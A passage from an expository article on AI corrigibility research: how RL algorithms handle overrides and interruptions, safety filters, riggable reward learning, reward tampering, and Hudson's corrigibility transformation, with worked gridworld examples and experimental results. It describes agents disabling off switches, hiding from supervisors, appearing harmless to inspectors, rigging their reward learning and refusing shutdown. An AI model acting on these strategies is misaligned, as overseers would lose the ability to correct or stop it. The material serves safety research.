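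The objectives also differ in whether they encourage an agent to evade overrides, and how. The agent might steer towards situations where overrides are rarer, for example by hiding from a supervisor, or it might shape its policy to avoid triggering them, for example by appearing harmless to an inspector. Maximising total reward can favour both strategies. The fourth objective can favour only the first, and the second and third objectives favour neither.

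### When the fourth objective has no solution

The fourth objective requires a policy to select the best action according to values that depend on the policy. Langlois and Everitt give an example with three actions in which no policy meets this requirement. Action 1 gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, action 2 gives −2 and ends it, and action 3 gives 1 and lets the agent choose again. The discount factor is 0.9. The override applies only if the policy selects action 3 with certainty, and it makes the agent execute action 2 instead.

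Actions 1 and 2 are always worth 2 and −2. Let α be the probability of selecting action 3, and suppose the policy otherwise selects action 1. As long as α is below 1, the value of action 3 satisfies

Q(3) = 1 + 0.9 × [(1 − α) × 2 + α × Q(3)]

which gives Q(3) = 2 + 0.8 / (1 − 0.9α). If α is 1, the agent will execute action 2 at its next choice, so Q(3) = 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8.

| Chance of selecting action 3 | Value of action 3 | Best action |
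|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.80 | 3 |
| 50% | 3.45 | 3 |
| 99% | 9.34 | 3 |
| 100% | −0.80 | 1 |

Any policy that might select action 1 should switch to action 3 entirely, and a policy that always selects action 3 should switch to action 1. Total reward has no maximum here either, because it rises towards 10 as α approaches 1 but drops to −2 at α = 1. But a policy that selects action 3 with probability 99% earns 9.27, so a designer who maximises total reward can get close to 10.

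### How the algorithms learn these values

After each step, Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa record the situation o, the *executed* action a, the reward r and the next situation o′. They then move Q(o, a) a little towards

r + γ × (value of the next action in o′)

Q-learning uses the highest value in the table as the value of the next action, Virtual Sarsa uses the value of an action drawn from the chosen policy, and Empirical Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent executes next.

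Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the correct values for a world without overrides, and that Empirical Sarsa converges if its objective has a solution. The proofs require the agent to execute every action in every situation infinitely often, and overrides can prevent this. If a supervisor always blocks an action, the agent never executes it and can't learn its value, however often it selects the action at random.

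### The 2021 experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on two small grids from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple environments for studying safety problems. To reach the goal in Off-Switch, the agent has to pass through a tile where an interruption may freeze it for the rest of the episode. The agent can disable the interruption by stepping on a button elsewhere in the grid.

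*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses the same environment and gives a score of 42 for the direct route if no interruption occurs, and 38 for the detour to the button. The direct route has a 50% chance of interruption, so it averages 21 if we assume that a frozen agent scores 0. An agent that ignores interruptions compares 42 with 38 and leaves the button alone, while one that counts them compares 21 with 38 and presses it. The score doesn't penalize pressing the button, so a tester has to watch what the agent does.

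In Whisky-Gold, the agent can collect a small reward by drinking whisky on its way to the goal, but after that many of its actions are random. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid. Once the agent drank the whisky, a random action replaced the one it selected 90% of the time and usually led away from the goal.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
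| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

A designer would want "no" in both columns, but no algorithm achieves this. The freeze and the drunken stumbling both override later actions, so an algorithm either counts both or ignores both. A third environment, which simulates oversight, also separated the objectives as the theory predicts.

The paper's main text gives 100 million training steps and 15 runs per algorithm for these two grids, while its appendix gives 10 million steps and 10 runs. According to the appendix, all runs of the same algorithm ended with the same behaviour. In Off-Switch, however, individual runs of Virtual Sarsa switched between strategies during training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

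The results also showed that the difference in behaviour between Q-learning and Sarsa depends on which next action the algorithm uses in its update. *AI Safety Gridworlds* had attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following ("on-policy") or about another one ("off-policy"), but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and behaves like Q-learning.

### Overrides in newer learning systems

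The 2021 results come mostly from algorithms that store a separate value for every situation and action. Many current agents are neural networks that learn by policy gradients, a method that makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. Langlois and Everitt tried one such method, REINFORCE, in the one-step problem, where it averaged −0.54. It behaved differently from the other four algorithms, and Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to later work.

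What an agent learns from policy gradients depends heavily on which action is credited when an override occurs. Engineers who use safety filters often credit the agent's proposed action with the results of the action the filter substituted, so the agent learns to do well with the filter in place. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) studied filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. They proved that the best achievable value is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or as part of the policy. For some methods with random policies, the learning updates are also identical.

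They also describe a problem they call action aliasing. Suppose that throttle settings up to 1 are safe and the best setting is 0.5. If a filter changes proposals of 3 and 5 to 1, both earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to lower its proposal from 5 to 3 and may never reach the safe range. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the square of the correction. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 for proposing 3 and 1.6 for proposing 5. This suits a filter, which is meant to keep the agent away from unsafe actions. But if a person's stop commands triggered the same penalty, the agent would have a further reason to prevent them.

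*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent converges to the best policy that satisfies the safety constraints if it trains with a filter that prevents every violation and restricts the agent as little as possible. The paper also cites earlier findings that a policy unaware of its filter may keep attempting unsafe actions. *FAITH* (2026) likewise trains the policy through the filter so that the policy can adapt to it, without adding a safety term to the reward.

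In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drones to reach a destination through traffic while a supervisor sometimes took over the steering. The part of the network that selects actions doesn't learn from what happens during a takeover, but the part that predicts future reward does. The predictions therefore reflect takeovers, as in Empirical Sarsa. By Langlois and Everitt's analysis, such an agent could learn to avoid situations where it expects a takeover. The experiment doesn't show whether the drones would do this, because the takeovers in training came at random times that they couldn't influence.

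Conrad and colleagues did test how well the drone flew after it regained control. A standard agent saw which actions had occurred but not whether it had selected them. In matched flights with and without a takeover, the takeover led to a later collision in 15% of cases for this agent. The rate was 4% to 6% for agents that also received their own last proposal and a signal showing whether someone had overridden it. So even if an agent should ignore overrides when it values actions, it may need to know about past ones to interpret its own history.

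*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) also tests language models in gridworlds, including Off-Switch. If a language model knows the grid only from a written description, its choice may reflect its earlier training or its instructions, so we learn little about the four objectives from it. A closer test would train two copies of a model under the same interruptions, crediting the proposed action in one copy and the executed action in the other, and then offer each copy a button.

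### Choosing how to model an override

Langlois and Everitt point out that one algorithm can behave well in both gridworlds if the designer chooses which action to record. Suppose a drunk agent selects "right" and stumbles left. If "left" is recorded, Q-learning learns only that going left leads left. If "right" is recorded, it learns that "right" often fails after whisky, so it assigns a lower value to drinking the whisky. The designer can record the selected action in the whisky gridworld and the executed action in the off-switch gridworld. This works only if the override depends on what the policy prescribes in the present situation, so it can't represent a supervisor who inspects the rest of the policy.

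The agent's model of the world should include an override if it will remain in use and the designer wants the agent to plan around it. Damage, worn hardware and permanent safety filters usually qualify. When computing values, the agent should ignore an override that exists only during training, such as a safety driver taking the wheel of a self-driving car, because it might otherwise come to rely on being rescued. It should also leave a stop button out of the calculation if trying to avoid the button would defeat the button's purpose.

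An agent that ignores overrides can earn less than it otherwise would. The warehouse robot keeps going out in the rain and averages 0.5 when it could earn 0.6 indoors. An agent that ignores the off switch also has no reason to protect it. If the button lay on the shortest route to the goal, the agent would step on it and disable the interruption. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop. Such mechanisms are harder for an agent to disable, whichever values it computes.

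Scheduled interruptions fit neither option. Orseau and Armstrong imagine an agent that someone shuts down at 2 a.m. every night. The agent must expect the shutdown so that it can finish or pause its work beforehand, but it should not try to prevent it. They suggest that this may require a completely different solution. One possibility is to apply the do-operator to the interruption, so that its probability stays the same whatever the agent does. In Off-Switch, the direct route is then worth 0.5 × 42 = 21 and the detour to the button 0.5 × 38 = 19, so the agent expects the interruption and still leaves the button alone. However, if someone else disables the interruption, the agent will wrongly keep planning for a shutdown that can no longer happen.

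## Writing goals in terms of a policy the agent does not follow

An agent usually achieves less of its goal if someone changes the goal or shuts the agent down, so an agent that foresees these changes has a reason to prevent them. Leaving the changes out of its planning removes that reason, but the agent then plans with a false model of the world. Another approach is to let the agent predict the real world as accurately as it can, but define its goal so that its reward depends on what would have happened under some other policy.

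### An agent that picks its own instructions

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Banking brings rewards more easily than medicine, so the goal of becoming a banker is worth 10 and that of becoming a doctor 1. If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father 1. The child therefore asks the mother, even though her answer teaches the child nothing.

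This can lead an agent to act against every goal it might adopt. Suppose we add to the example that the mother lives far away, so that asking her subtracts 2 under either goal. A future banker and a future doctor would both rather skip the journey, but the child still makes it because going is worth 8 and skipping it is worth 1.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's policy changes the reward function it can expect to end up with. An agent can still manipulate a process when it can't change the odds of each reward function. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if its own side loses. Either way, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a white victory. But losing on purpose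 is easier than winning, so an agent that wins half its games can raise its expected reward from 0.5 to nearly 1 by reversing the rule. They therefore propose a stronger condition, calling a process "uninfluenceable" if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change.

### The policy counterfactual

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, had already given a construction that meets this condition. Let X be the event that settles the agent's instructions, such as "the parent says banker". The designer picks a default policy π₀, and the reward uses the probability y that X would have happened under that policy:

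y(h) = Σₛ P(s | h) × P(X | s, do(π₀))

Reward = y(h) × R₁ + (1 − y(h)) × R₀

Here s is the hidden state at the start, R₁ is the reward function meant for the case where X happens, and R₀ is the one meant for the case where it does not. This is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense because P(s | h) conditions on what the agent actually observed.

The agent can't gain by influencing y, because what would happen under π₀ from a given starting state doesn't depend on what the agent actually does. Its actions may reveal more about s, but the average of its possible later beliefs equals its present belief, so it can't expect to shift y in its favor.

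If the child's default policy is to ask the father, the reward function is the doctor's whichever parent the child really asks:

| Which answer sets the goal | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father |
|---|---|---|
| The answer the child gets | 10 | 1 |
| The answer under the default policy | 1 | 1 |

If there were a 20% chance that the father would say "banker", both values would be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. Including the cost of the journey would then make asking the father the better choice.

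The default policy doesn't have to be a good one. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks. Half the attendees are adults, and each attendee's looks suggest the right age group two thirds of the time. The robot loses 1 if it asks for ID. A person checks 1% of attendees, corrects any mistake and fines the robot 1 for it. At the bar, a drink earns 1 if the customer has a wristband and loses 1 otherwise. Let the default policy be to check everybody's ID, under which only adults would have wristbands. If the robot serves drinks in the best way for each goal, its policies at the door have these values per attendee:

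| Who gets a wristband | Real wristbands count | Wristbands under the default policy count |
|---|---|---|
| Those who look adult | 0.497 | 0.167 |
| Everybody | 0.990 | 0.163 |

With the ordinary goal, the robot gives everybody a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. With the counterfactual goal, extra wristbands would only bring the robot more fines. The robot never checks an ID itself, because a check would cost more than it gained.

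However, this goal also stops people from steering the robot with real wristbands, which now matter only as evidence about age. The same paper proposes a "causal counterfactual" for cases where people want real control. In the example, drinks count only for attendees whom a person happened to check. The robot can't affect who gets checked, and a checked attendee has a wristband only if they are an adult. For someone who looks too young, handing out a wristband is worth 1/300 − 2/300 = −1/300, and withholding it is worth 1/300 − 1/300 = 0.

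### Disbelief and compensation

Armstrong and O'Rourke group these constructions with two others under the name "indifference". One makes an agent behave as if some event Z could never happen. The designer gives the agent a constant reward c whenever Z occurs, so that a policy π is worth

P(Z) × c + (1 − P(Z)) × (value of π if Z does not occur)

If the agent can't influence Z, only the last factor varies between policies, and the agent ranks them as if Z were impossible.

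The other method compensates an agent for a change of goal. When its reward function switches from R to R′ after history h, the agent receives

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, h)

where V* is the value of the best policy under R, and V the value under R′ of the policy it will really follow. If the child switched from banking to medicine, the payment would be 10 − 1 = 9, which leaves nothing to gain by preventing the switch. But the authors note that the agent also has no reason to protect the payment scheme, since it would expect the same total reward without it.

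### Counterfactual updates to a reward function

The policy counterfactual concerns an event that settles the goal. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to an agent whose user may keep revising its reward function. The agent maximises

Σₜ R(sₜ; θ̃ₜ)

where sₜ is the *real* state at step t, and θ̃ₜ describes the reward function that the user would have installed by then if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy. In the child's case, let the safe policy be to ask the father. Asking the mother really does install the banker's reward function, but the agent still scores the result by the doctor's, so both actions are worth 1.

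Their own example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function starts out rewarding rocks. It changes to the intended one if the agent visits the user, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles. The best policy depends on which reward function the agent maximises:

| Reward function that the agent maximises | Best policy |
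|---|---|
| Whichever is installed at each step | Change the settings to reward both, then collect both |
| The present one, allowing for later changes | Avoid the user and collect rocks |
| The present one, ignoring later changes | Don't avoid the user, and end up collecting diamonds |
| The one the user would install under the safe policy | Collect diamonds |

In the last row, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent has learned how the user makes corrections, so it can predict the result of that visit.

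Everitt and colleagues show that the only reason such an agent could have to influence its installed reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. This result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, that it carries no information about how the world works, and that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function is installed. The remaining motive can still be harmful, since an agent might interrogate its user by force to find out what the user would have wanted.

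The agent may also ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. Suppose the agent breaks a vase and the user responds by adding a penalty for breakages. Under the safe policy, the vase would not have broken and the user might never have thought of the penalty, so the agent gives it no weight. This is a serious weakness in a method for keeping agents open to correction, because people often discover what to correct by watching the agent.

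### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, uses a counterfactual that is closer to the agent's real situation. The agent can actually refuse updates without penalty. Its goal rewards each action according to how well that action would serve the original goal if the agent refused updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them.

Let G be the original goal, consisting of a reward function and a discount factor. Each action a now comes in two versions: a₀ refuses any update that arrives during the action, and a₁ accepts it. The transformed goal has the reward

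R_C(o, aᵢ) = Q_G(o, a₀) + δ × (1 if i = 1, and 0 if i = 0)

and a discount factor of zero, so that the agent maximises only this immediate score. Q_G(o, a₀) is the expected discounted reward, under the original goal, of taking a in situation o while refusing updates and then pursuing G. The bonus δ can be any positive number.

Hudson's shutdown gridworld adapts Off-Switch, with a reward of 32 for reaching the goal, a discount factor of 0.95 and a 90% chance of shutdown at the tile unless the agent has pressed the button. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the route past the button takes 16. Without a shutdown, they are worth 32 × 0.95¹⁰ = 19.2 and 32 × 0.95¹⁶ = 14.1. If we treat each route as a single action and use Hudson's bonus of 8, the values are:

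| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Press the button, refuse shutdown | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Press the button, accept shutdown | 14.1 | 22.1 |

An agent with the original goal takes the direct route and refuses shutdown. If it couldn't refuse, it would press the button, because that route would be worth 14.1 and the direct route only 1.9. Since it can refuse without penalty, pressing the button would waste six steps. The transformed goal ranks the routes the same way but makes acceptance worth 8 more on each, so an agent with that goal takes the direct route and lets the tile shut it down.

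In the gridworld, the agent chooses one step at a time, so the value of a step has to be calculated as if the agent will pursue the original goal later. At the first step, the agent hasn't yet reached the tile, so refusing then achieves nothing. If the score used the agent's real later behaviour, which is to accept the shutdown, heading straight for the goal would score 1.9 + 8 = 9.9 and heading for the button would score 14.1 + 8 = 22.1, so the agent would press the button. The formula avoids this by using a continuation in which the agent also refuses at the tile, although the agent won't do so and the designer doesn't want it to.

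The zero discount factor also matters because it makes the agent ignore later scores. With a discount factor of 0.95, a bonus of 8 at every step would be worth up to 8 / 0.05 = 160, and the agent could do better by wandering about than by finishing its task.

### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the best actions in every situation would stay the same even if updates sent through designated channels had no effect. The main theorem applies to every "basic" goal, meaning one that places no value in itself on which goal the agent has. It has two parts:

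- The transformed goal is corrigible.
- Until someone sends an update, an agent with the transformed goal can do as well by the original goal as an agent that pursues the original goal directly.

The first part holds because the score depends only on what would happen if the agent refused. Updates have no effect in that case, so making them ineffective everywhere would not change any score. The second part holds because both agents choose the same actions apart from the decision to accept or refuse.

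The second part requires that the agent's goal affect the rest of the world only through its actions. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker would violate a condition of this kind if he read the agent's goal before deciding whether to stop. Hudson expects most violations to favour the transformed goal, since people are likely to cooperate more readily with an agent they can correct.

The score doesn't depend on what happens after the action, so a trainer can deliver it after the agent chooses and before it acts. Any change the agent makes to its beliefs or its goal then comes too late to affect the score. This answers a 2015 objection to compensating an agent for a shutdown. Nate Soares and colleagues objected that an agent that receives what it expected to earn can gain by deceiving itself into expecting more. The revised version of *Corrigibility Transformation* for a 2026 machine learning conference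 adds that no corrigible goal would perform better.

An agent could still build another agent that resists correction. Hudson extends the transformation by letting an agent refuse updates to every agent it creates and penalising it for creating one that lacks the same property. This extension requires a definition of when one agent has created another, which Hudson leaves to later research.

### The experiments

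Hudson tested the method in a gridworld with two shutdown tiles, each with its own button. Only one tile counted as a designated channel, so the intended behaviour was to disable the other tile and accept a shutdown from this one. Neural networks first practised good routes for 512 episodes while refusing shutdown, and then learned from their own behaviour for 1,024 more. Each method had 64 training runs. When both tiles were active at the start, the trained agents did the following with the designated one:

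| Training method | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Disabled the tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed goal | 89% | 0% | 3% |
| Ordinary reward | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Extra reward of 2 for shutting down | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Extra reward of 128 for shutting down | 9% | 75% | 11% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 0% | 63% |

The tile sent its signal 90% of the time, so 89% is close to full acceptance. When the designated tile was off from the start, agents with the transformed goal always reached the goal square.

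In a second gridworld, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit. Picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update to a policy that collects only ripe fruit. Agents with the transformed goal accepted this update in 95% to 98% of trials, depending on how much fruit there was, compared with about 5% for the ordinary reward. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit, picking fewer than one per trial, compared with about eight for ordinary agents. A large extra reward for accepting worked almost as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74% when fruit was scarce.

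These results show that small networks can learn the transformed goal. They are weaker evidence about the alternatives, because some agents didn't learn what their rewards favoured. An agent with an extra reward of 128 for shutting down would have earned most by stepping back onto the tile until it shut down, but the trained agents walked on to the goal. Hudson also described the transformed goal to language models in a prompt, which then almost never used an option to disable a monitor watching them.

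### Learning what a refusal would lead to

All these designs require an agent to predict the results of behaviour it doesn't engage in. With the policy counterfactual and the counterfactual update, the imagined history diverges from the real one over time. After a year, the agent must estimate what its user would want if the agent had followed the safe policy all year. Everitt and colleagues think an agent can learn this if the user makes updates in a stable way that is the same in both histories. A user whose views change through working with the agent may not meet that condition.

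*Defining corrigible and useful goals*, an earlier post by Hudson, argues that the transformation avoids much of this problem because refusal is a real option. The post contrasts the transformation with asking an agent to assume that it will not shut down. If someone has pressed a reliable shutdown button, only bizarre possibilities fit that assumption, and the agent would base its choice on them.

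But an agent that always accepts updates never finds out what happens when it refuses one. The post answers that policies of accepting and refusing have the same results when nobody sends an update, so ordinary experience supplies most of the data. For the rest, the agent must sometimes refuse during training. Operators can repeat an important request, and an agent that refuses 1% of requests at random will refuse three in a row only once in a million times. Hudson conjectures that the refusal rate could fall to zero during training. This works for a harmless agent in a grid, but a powerful agent would have to try refusing while people are trying to stop it, which is when a refusal could do the most damage.

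An inaccurate prediction doesn't weaken the preference for accepting, because the same estimate appears in the scores of a₀ and a₁. But it can change which action the agent chooses. If the agent believes that a refusal fails with probability f, the direct route in the gridworld has a value of 19.2 × (1 − 0.9f) before the bonus, and pressing the button is better once f exceeds about 29%. Hudson suggests calculating the value as if the refusal succeeds. That restores the ranking, but if refusals seldom succeed, the agent is again predicting a situation it has hardly ever seen.

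A commenter on the post objected that the method assumes causal decision theory, which language models might not follow. Hudson agrees that this is a limitation but expects ordinary training to favour causal reasoning. If it doesn't, Hudson proposes training for causal reasoning explicitly, but doubts that this would be robust. The assumption matters because the agent is supposed to care only about its immediate score. An agent that chose its whole policy, as in functional decision theory, could reason that its present score depends on how the same policy acted earlier, which might give it a reason to act now for the sake of later scores.

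### When preventing an update is free

The transformation discourages the agent from preventing an update only if doing so would lower its score. If the button lay on a 10-step route and the shortest route around it took 11 steps, stepping on the button would score 27.2 and avoiding it 26.2, so the agent would step on it and disable the tile. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent would take the same route if the tile had no effect. The theorem rules out only a motive for preventing updates, so the agent can still prevent them by accident.

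Hudson acknowledges this and concludes that developers must make the channels hard to disrupt. Hudson suggests using many signals at once, including a switch that shuts the agent down if any other channel stops working. Developers would still have to foresee which ordinary actions could disable all the channels together.

They would also have to list every legitimate way of stopping the agent. In the first gridworld, the agent was meant to disable the tile that was not a designated channel, and an agent with the transformed goal has the usual reasons to do so. If an engineer could stop the agent only by pulling a plug that nobody had listed, the agent would have the same reasons to guard the plug.
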